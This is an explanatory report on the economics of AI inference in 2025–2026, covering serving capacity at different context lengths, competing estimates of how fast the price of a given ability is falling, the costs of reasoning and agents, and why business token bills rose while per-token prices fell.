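| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Requests per second | All tokens per second, input and output |
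|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 20 million | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 6 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 million | 65 billion |

Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts output 40-fold, but the total number of tokens processed falls only about threefold. Most of the drop in output comes from the model having more to read for each answer, since a request with 128,000 input tokens contains about 14 times as many tokens as one with 8,000. The remaining factor of about three arises because each token takes more resources to process in a long input.

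Either number can mislead. Counting only output tokens makes long inputs seem to raise the cost of AI 40 times, even though each answer draws on 16 times as much material. Google counts all tokens when it reports its traffic, and by that measure capacity would drop only modestly even if the number of answers fell sharply.

The estimate for long inputs is also too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. If 92% of a 128,000-token input came from a cache, the model would have to process only about 10,000 new tokens, though it would still have to compare each of them with the whole input.

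Better hardware will help at every length. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow about 3.4× a year for both short and long inputs. At that rate, it would be about three years before the same class of chips could produce as many output tokens from 128,000-token inputs as they could from 8,000-token inputs at the end of 2025.

### Why agents need long contexts, and what they pay for them

A model's parameters don't change after training, so an agent can use what it learned earlier in a job only if that information is still in its context or in notes it can reread. Long contexts are one way to let models learn on the job. Epoch AI calculated that an agent recording two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would fill even a million-token window in about half an hour. Text is more compact, and a year of what a person reads and thinks at work might fit into about 35 million tokens. Developers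 also want longer windows for reinforcement learning, since a model can't practise a task that is too long for its context.

Agents use a lot of cached input, which lowers the average price of a token. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that Chris Clark, co-founder of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, named this as one cause of the fall in token prices during 2026. The average can fall this way even if no provider changes its price list.

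The cost of a task can rise at the same time. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a model, and each call adds 2,500 tokens to the conversation and produces 500 tokens of output. The agent uses GPT-6 Astra and clears its context whenever the conversation reaches 50,000 tokens. Its owner then switches to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose listed prices are all at least 20% lower, and raises the limit to 250,000 tokens.

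| | GPT-6 Astra, cleared at 50,000 tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra, never cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2.4 million tokens, $2.4 | 12.4 million tokens, $5.0 |
| New input, including storage | 250,000 tokens, $3.1 | 250,000 tokens, $2.5 |
| Output | 50,000 tokens, $2.5 | 50,000 tokens, $2.0 |
| Cost of the task | $8.0 | $9.5 |
| Average price per million tokens | $3.0 | $0.75 |

The average price per token falls by three quarters, yet the task costs almost a fifth more. The longer context may still be worth the money, for example if the agent no longer has to reread files it had cleared from its context.

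The cost also grows faster than the number of calls. Each call resends the whole conversation, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cached input unless earlier content is cleared. A 200-call version of this task would read about 50 million cached tokens, and its later calls would pass the 272,000-token threshold, above which the standard price no longer applies.

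## How fast is the price of a given ability falling?

Published estimates of how fast the price is falling range from 7% to more than 99% a year. They draw on similar data, and most of the spread comes from what each analyst holds constant. Developers seldom change a model's price after release. Instead, they release new models that offer more ability for the money, so the estimated rate depends on how an analyst compares a new model with an old one.

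### Four ways to measure the same market

Suppose a market has one model, A, which scores 60 on a test, costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per task. A year later, A costs $9.50 and two other models are available. Model B also scores 60 and costs $2, but uses 20,000 tokens per task. Model C scores 80 and costs $10.

| Method | What it holds constant | Change in price | Fall in a year |
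|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one model's price | The model | $10 to $9.50 | 5% |
| Find the cheapest model above a threshold | A minimum score of 60 | $10 to $2 | 80% |
| Regress price on ability | The average ability of models on sale | $10 to $4.56 | 54% |
| Price a completed task | A minimum score of 60, and the work done | $0.10 to $0.04 | 60% |

The regression adjusts the average price for the change in average score. In the second year, the geometric mean price is $5.75, and the average score has risen from 60 to 66.7. Suppose that models scoring 20 points higher typically cost twice as much. The extra 6.7 points then add 26% to the price, so we divide $5.75 by 1.26 to get $4.56, the price adjusted to a score of 60. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers, which also improve quickly.

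All four numbers are correct. A customer who stays with model A saves 5%, while one who switches to the cheapest adequate model pays 80% less per token but only 60% less for the same work.

### The cheapest model above a threshold

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the threshold method to prices per token from November 2021 to February 2025. They used six benchmarks and set a threshold at each new record score. For each threshold, they selected every model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of the prices. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted three to one. They excluded reasoning models, which use so many tokens that the price per token is misleading.

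The table follows the original GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

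The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months, and the fitted line falls 40-fold a year. But nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months, and the threshold is low, since random guessing would score about 25%.

Across all the thresholds, prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The two extremes differ much less in total decline than in annual rate. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell most slowly, from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months, or 27-fold. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, or about 60-fold. This second trend is based on only four prices, and a 60-fold fall in seven months is equivalent to a fall of many hundreds-fold a year.

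Cottier and colleagues found that the median rate of price decline rose to 200× a year when they excluded prices from before 2024. They were unsure whether such rapid falls would last.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Stanford's AI Index 2025 report found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 22× a year. This widely quoted figure has the same basis as Cottier's data, which contain the same two prices.

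### The cheapest way to finish the work

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimate for whole benchmark runs, a price fall of 5× to 10× a year, is lower than Cottier's. They also studied a later period and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens would have made less difference to Cottier's own results. Cottier's team checked six of its trends against the cost of full evaluations. In the trend with the largest gap, the price fell 400× a year per token and 200× a year per evaluation. But this check did not include reasoning models, which matter much more in the later data.

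The rate also depends heavily on the score. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026) extended the method to September 2026 in *The plunging price of thought*. For each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess, they looked for the cheapest way to reach it with any model, reasoning setting or token budget. They estimate that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13× a year. It fell 7× to 10× a year on games and 16× to 19× a year on mathematics, according to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

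In the summary's example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. The price fell more than 80× a year, far faster than average, because the comparison begins when the ability was new. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter at first (75× a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7× a year). One possible reason is that a developer can charge extra for an ability no competitor offers yet. The slowdown is pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

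Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the GPQA threshold as 81.25%, while the summary gives 75%. The two agree if the lower figure is adjusted for guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest would score 81.25% on average. Tom's Hardware also notes that the chart comparing AI with other technologies uses extrapolated figures for the years before 2023.

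Two smaller analyses found faster falls. The LessWrong post *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* measured the cost of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and then revise it. The cost of matching the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3. Costs halved roughly every two months, or fell 64× a year. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, Benjamin Dichter used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task to estimate a fall of about 30× a year.

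### Competition, hardware and algorithms

Prices can fall because chips improve, because models and software improve, or because sellers accept smaller profits. The cause matters for forecasts. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can push a price down only to the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

To separate the three causes, Gundlach and colleagues first compared how fast prices fell for all models and for open-weight models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fell faster across the whole market than for open-weight models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins on other models. They then removed the effect of better hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls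 30% a year, which gives a hardware factor of 1.43 (1/0.7).

| Step | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall for all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Annual fall for open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition: first row divided by second | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms: second row divided by hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The first row is the product of the last three. Competition made a large difference on the mathematics test and very little on the science test, but the factor left for algorithms is about 3× a year on both.

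The hardware figure may be slightly wrong. The Epoch AI estimate behind it is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean a factor of 1.3 and leave about 3.6× for algorithms. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49× would leave 3.1×, so the answer stays near 3× either way.

Other doubts are more serious. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 1.5× to 6.8× a year on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4× to 7.9× on the mathematics test. "Algorithms" also covers everything left over, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It probably includes some hardware gains too, because chip performance per dollar is based on peak arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis found with Nvidia's Blackwell chips that tokens per dollar can rise much faster than peak speed per dollar when memory and the links between chips also improve.

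The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The figures above come from models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than better chips alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. The 3× a year figure therefore applies to the models with the best value, and it covers only the cost of running them. The compute needed to train models must be measured separately.

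### What happened to the average price

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices across the market, not just the best deal. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages, and estimated the ability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026 and use about 500 models that have both prices and scores.

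Zhu reports that the natural log of the price fell by 0.07 a year for models that stayed on sale. This means their prices fell by about 7% a year, since e^−0.07 is about 0.93.

The hedonic index comes from this regression:

log price = constant + β × ability + month effect

The coefficient β measures how much prices tend to rise with ability, and the month effects measure how prices change over time at constant ability. Because the premium for ability was shrinking, Zhu fitted the regression over successive 13-month periods and joined the results into one index. The index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%.

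The index can be split into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average ability

The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the rise in ability lowered the index by 0.58 a year, for a net change of 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. The average model on sale became slightly more expensive and considerably better, so the improvement accounts for the entire fall in the index.

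The index fell in a few steps as new models arrived. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contributed much of the February drop, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini contributed much of the September drop. Models already on sale hardly affected the index in those months.

From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so a modest fall or rise is possible. Zhu's first version had reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year through August 2026. The revised version excludes August because that month's prices came from live web pages that listed a different set of models, and this change of source caused much of the apparent fall.

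#### How contaminated benchmarks affect the result

A model that has seen test questions during training can score above its real ability. Zhu looked for signs of this in ten benchmarks that link the scores of older and newer models. Nine had enough data to check, and six of those worked differently for models released in different years. Training on the test questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between the generations could too.

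Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it did change the gaps between their estimated abilities, which are needed to value an improvement in a hedonic index. The table shows the results for three ways of handling the uncertainty in the ability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
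|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible abilities (the main method) | 0.51, or 40% a year | 0.34, or 29% |
| Regression calibration, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75, or 53% | 0.35, or 30% |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89, or 59% | 0.38, or 32% |

Without the six suspect benchmarks, only the last estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the size of the estimated decline depends on tests whose reliability is in doubt. Removing them doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate, because they may also contain real information about ability.

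#### The price per completed task

Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method, the index rose by 0.31 or 0.79 a year or fell by 0.48. All the intervals included zero, so the data do not establish a decline.

They do not contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13× a year either. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months and could not account for changes in a model's own token use over time. Only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs are in the per-task data, and Zhu concludes that the data cannot be used to test their result.

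### Why the estimates differ so much

The table gives the main results in the same units. A fall of 5× means the price ends the year at a fifth of its starting level.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The same model over time, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Models on sale, adjusted for ability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× | 40% |
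| Gundlach and colleagues | Best deals, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× | 80% to 90% |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13× | 92% |
| Cottier and colleagues | Cheapest model above a score, per token | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9× to 900× | 89% to 99.9% |

One cause is the difference between the best deal and the average listing. A single cheap new model can cut the lowest price by 90% even if every other seller keeps charging the same, but it has little effect on an average of hundreds of listings. Gundlach and colleagues ran a regression with nearly the same form as Zhu's, using a benchmark score in place of the general measure of ability. When they included all models instead of only the best deals, the estimated annual price decline on GPQA Diamond shrank from 5.3× to 3.8×.

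That is still well above Zhu's 1.7×, so something else must contribute to the difference. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of ability, much as the threshold studies do, and found that it fell by only 37% and 57% a year, or 1.6× and 2.3×.

The age of the ability seems to explain much of this difference. Zhu's two thresholds were the median and the 75th percentile of models on sale in January 2025, which some models had already passed. Cottier's thresholds began with a record-breaking model at its launch price, which is when Emberson and Roodman find that costs fall fastest. Zhu's slower rate of 1.6× is close to the 1.7× that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band of scores. The price of an old ability may already be so low that it has little room to fall.

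The estimated rate also depends on the period measured. Prices fell exceptionally fast in 2024, which is at the centre of Cottier's data but before Zhu's main results begin. Zhu's index moves in such large steps that starting in February 2025 instead of January reduces the annual decline from 0.51 to 0.43.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. For 56 models with usage data from the platform OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that the hedonic index fell by 1.94 a year in logs, or about 7×. With models weighted by usage, it fell by 3.07, or about 22×. These rates overlap with those of the threshold studies, though they come from a small sample on one platform. They suggest that an index that gives little-used models the same weight as popular ones may understate the gains available to typical customers.

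Contamination can also distort the threshold method, because a cheap new model that has learned to do well on a particular test may pass the threshold without matching the older model on real work. Emberson and Roodman doubt that this alone explains their result. A small model may also match a large one's score on science questions while storing far fewer facts, so the lower price doesn't buy quite the same product.

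Finally, all these studies start from list prices, which many customers don't pay. Zhu's prices leave out discounts for caching, large customers and work that can wait. Like Cottier, Zhu assumes three input tokens for every output token. The median request in SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions had more than 200 times as much input as output, and most input in such sessions comes from the cache. A price index for that kind of work could change at a very different rate.

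For someone who can switch models freely and check that the replacement works, the most relevant range is the 5× to 13× yearly price drop from the studies of whole tasks. Someone who keeps using the same model should expect almost no drop.

### The price cuts of 2026

List prices began to fall in the second half of 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS. Some of the cuts came through cheaper new models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. It is cheaper than Opus 5, and its prices are 20% below the $5 and $25 that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

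Fable 5.1, released in September, came with a 75% cut in the price of cache writes, which store input for later requests to reuse. But the average cost of a task on Artificial Analysis's index rose from $3.14 for Fable 5 to $3.69 for Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The newer model's reasoning and answers cost more.

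Indices of what customers pay per token fell much further than these list prices. By late October 2026, the index from Ramp, an expense management company, was 48% below its peak, and the one from the data company Silicon Data was 54% below. Much of the decline seems to have come early. The LLM Token Expenditure Index fell from above $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents by September 5, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

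The average price customers pay can fall without any price cuts, because it also depends on what they buy. The table shows how much each of four changes would lower it. The caching examples use GPT-6 Astra's prices per million tokens, which are $10 for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. They assume that 1% of tokens are output and that storage is free.

| Change | Fall in the average price per token |
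|---|---|
| All list prices fall by 20% | 20% |
| Customers move half their tokens to models that cost a sixth as much per token | 42% |
| The cached share of input rises from 70% to 90% | 43% |
| The price of cached input falls from $1 to $0.25, with 90% of input cached | 28% |

Either the second or the third change would produce most of the fall in the Ramp and Silicon Data indices without any price cuts. Both changes are plausible. Tom's Hardware reported in September that mid-tier models offered about 90% of the ability of flagships for a sixth of the cost, and agents, which reuse most of their input, were becoming more common.

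No published figures show how much of the decline came from price cuts, cheaper models or cached tokens. The available evidence suggests that customers' choices account for more than half. A 20% cut to all list prices would explain only about a third of the drop in either index on a log scale. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August, 72% kept the same price, although the token index fell steeply over the summer. Fable 5.1 came out only days before September 5, so its cheaper caching can explain little of the fall up to that date.

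This estimate could be too high. Zhu's count gives every model the same weight, although a few popular models account for much of the spending. For a customer who mainly runs agents on Fable 5.1, cheaper caching could matter more than any change in habits. The indices also don't adjust for ability. Customers who moved to cheaper models that did the job equally well got the same ability for less, but if some accepted weaker models to save money, part of the fall in price reflects lower quality.

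## Why do bills rise when tokens get cheaper?

A lower price per token reduces a customer's bill only if the customer doesn't buy proportionally more tokens. Many customers did buy proportionally more in 2026, because some new models read and write far more text than their predecessors to do the same job, and because customers gave them more and longer jobs.

### More tokens for the same job

When Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, it kept the price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But the average cost of a task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from about $1.20 to $2.29, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output tokens per task. On two tests of office work, it also took about three times as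 many rounds of acting and reading the results. An agent resends its conversation in every round, so the extra rounds probably account for much of the remaining increase.

Sonnet 5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 (53 versus 47), but it also cost more per task than Opus 4.8 ($1.97), a stronger model with token prices two thirds higher.

The token count can rise even if the text stays the same. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and it produced about 30% more tokens from the same text. The listed price per token didn't change, so each page cost about 30% more.

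Other new models use fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed only a third as many as GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tests. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for each token, so the cost per task stayed about the same. OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its prices were only 20% lower for new input and output and 60% lower for cached input, so it must also have used fewer tokens.

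### What a task costs in late 2026

To calculate cost per task, Artificial Analysis adds up the list-price cost of a model's input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers. It divides the total for each test by the number of tasks, then averages these figures using each test's weight in the index. The table shows results from version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27. "Low" and "max" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

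| Model | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Released November 2026 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | October 2026 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | October 2026 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | October 2026 | 35 | $0.98 |

GPT-6.2 Sol costs 15% as much to run as GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving comes from the lower price per token, since Sol's input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's.

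The last few points of performance are expensive. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 3 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol and cost eight times as much per task. Raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort added 23 points but multiplied its cost by ten, even though the model and its token prices stayed the same.

Fable 5.2 has the highest score and the highest cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, it wrote 275 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 73 million for models in its price class. It also read 28.3 billion tokens. At $40 per million, the output alone would cost $11,000. The input would add about $5,700 if it all came from the cache at $0.20 per million, or $226,000 with no caching. Long agent sessions are affordable only because providers charge so little for input that a model has already processed.

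These costs can't be compared with those from earlier versions of the index. Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task in September and $13.04 on version 5 in October. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, adding coding in real software projects and scientific research workflows. A customer who moves from short questions to work of this kind would see a similar jump, even with the same model.

The rise in costs at the frontier began before 2026. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-holding models rose 3× to 18× a year. They also found that record scores grew 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores on the science test, but only 12% faster in programming and 14% faster in mathematics. Extra spending therefore seems to have mattered much more for progress in science than in the other two subjects.

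### Ord's case that reasoning brings a lasting cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reasoning models have changed who pays for progress. A developer pays once for a longer training run and can spread that cost over all its users, but if a model improves by writing longer answers, someone has to pay for the extra tokens in each answer.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gains due to better training from those due to longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason, with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, then drew a line through them to estimate what it would score using only as many tokens as the older model. Any advantage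 over the older model at that point comes from better training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH test, the longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Training still made these gains possible by teaching the model to use the extra tokens productively. The evidence comes from one pair of models. A straight line also fits poorly when scores approach 0% or 100%, but Ord notes that longer answers would still account for most of the gain if a curve were used instead.

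Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to improve results as much as 100 times more inference does. The estimate relies on two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In those charts, a tenfold increase in training compute raised scores about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching two tenfold increases in inference takes four in training. Ord concludes that developers will soon be unable to afford such increases in training, and that most further gains from reasoning will require ever longer answers.

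### What an agent costs per hour

Ord raised the same concern about agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He used a chart from METR, which measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. The chart shows how each agent's time horizon grows as spending on tokens rises. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage. The human engineers in METR's data cost about $120 an hour.

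Each agent had a task length at which its hourly cost was lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. That lowest cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. On tasks longer than the sweet spot, the hourly cost rose. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost per task rose 24-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the tasks became less than three times as long. On tasks near its limit of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, about three times as much as a person.

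An agent also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. If each failure costs as much as a success, each successful task costs twice what these rates suggest.

Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near their limits. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot cost against release date. Some agents improved suddenly at the end of a run because they had held back their answers, so it is hard to tell where their performance levelled off. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, so the estimated costs of those models could be several times too high.

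### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new, harder tasks often require much more inference. It disputes that the cost will persist, because Ord's hourly figures come only from models that were state of the art at release. Someone who waits can usually get the same result from a cheaper model.

Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That rate is about 5× a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that the cost of a fixed ability falls 5× to 10× a year.

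Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning too weak to support the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts each had few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from their compute axes. Better training methods can also change how much a model gains from extra compute. In one study, at a much smaller scale, an improved method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

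The fall in costs could slow. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a minimum size below which models can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle and to do especially well on benchmarks, so the savings may be smaller on real work than on benchmarks.

In a note, Epoch AI mentions a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that even a high initial cost may not matter if a person would charge more for the same work. In Ord's data, this comparison depends heavily on the task. Grok 4 cost 0.3% of the human wage at its sweet spot and about 11% at the start of its plateau, while o3 near its limit cost almost 300%.

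Ord and Epoch AI seem to disagree largely because they measure different things. Ord measures what a new model costs on the hardest tasks it can do, while Epoch AI measures how the cost of a fixed result changes over time. If a two-hour task initially costs $240 and the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, after one year it will cost $24 to $48. At that pace, an agent that starts at $350 an hour would reach the human rate of $120 an hour in about six to eight months. By then, however, the newest models may be doing longer tasks that cost just as much.

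Ord's and Epoch AI's forecasts do conflict. Ord expects practical use to fall further behind what the best agents can do. That would happen only if each generation started at a higher cost relative to human labour, and data on a handful of models without a trend over time can't establish this. Epoch AI's forecast depends on costs continuing to fall quickly for long agent tasks as well as for test questions.

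Results from late 2026 show costs moving in both directions. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at 15% of the cost less than three months after Astra's release, while Fable 5.2 cost twice as much per task as Fable 5.1.

### Token demand and serving capacity

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about 10× a year, while serving capacity was growing 3.4×. At those rates, the ratio of use to capacity would almost triple each year.

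Whether this leads to a shortage depends on the starting point. Epoch AI estimated potential demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the world's roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

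At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced 6 billion output tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, enough to meet even the high estimate of demand. At the growth rates above, demand would exceed that capacity in four or five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, capacity was already well below the high estimate.

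The calculation leaves out prompt caching, other users, other chips and the chips that developers need for training. The tenfold growth also includes tokens from models of all sizes. If much of the growth comes from small models, demand for computing power is growing more slowly than the token count.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of tokens from large models, because each token uses more of that capacity than one from a small model. Customers with valuable work, such as programming, would keep paying for large models. Others would move to smaller models, which are improving so quickly that these customers might not have to accept a less capable model than they use now.

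Prices since May give mixed evidence of a shortage. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6 Astra. By November, both companies had released better flagships at $8 for input and $40 for output. A severe shortage should have made such cuts unlikely, but competition or more efficient chips could have lowered prices despite a milder one.

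Use of smaller models has grown, as Epoch AI expected. Tom's Hardware reported that paid token use on OpenRouter rose 25-fold in the year to September 2026, and that the most popular model was the inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* describes a similar pattern among American businesses. In its first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models.

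### The Jevons paradox

People who expect AI spending to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheaper and people's new uses for it burned more coal than the engines saved.

For tokens, the condition follows from the spending identity:

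change in spending = growth in tokens ÷ fall in price, both expressed as factors

When the price per token falls, spending rises only if token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves, tripling token use raises spending by half, but a 50% increase in use lowers spending by a quarter. After a 20% price cut, use has to grow by 25% to keep spending level.

Customers also buy more tokens because models can now do new kinds of work, so cheaper tokens may not be the cause when spending rises. Simple totals for price and use can't separate the two effects.

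Spending also differs from chip or electricity use, which is closer to what Jevons originally studied. If a provider cuts its profit margin and customers buy more tokens from the same model in response, computing work increases even if spending stays flat. If they switch to a smaller model or use more cached input, computing work may hardly change.

### Business spending in the second half of 2026

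Ramp tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Their token spending rose 42% during July 2026, but then grew only 1.5% over August and September together, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Token use kept rising, so a seasonal lull is an unlikely explanation. Phillips reported that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Axios this was the first time Ramp had seen use rise while spending stayed flat.

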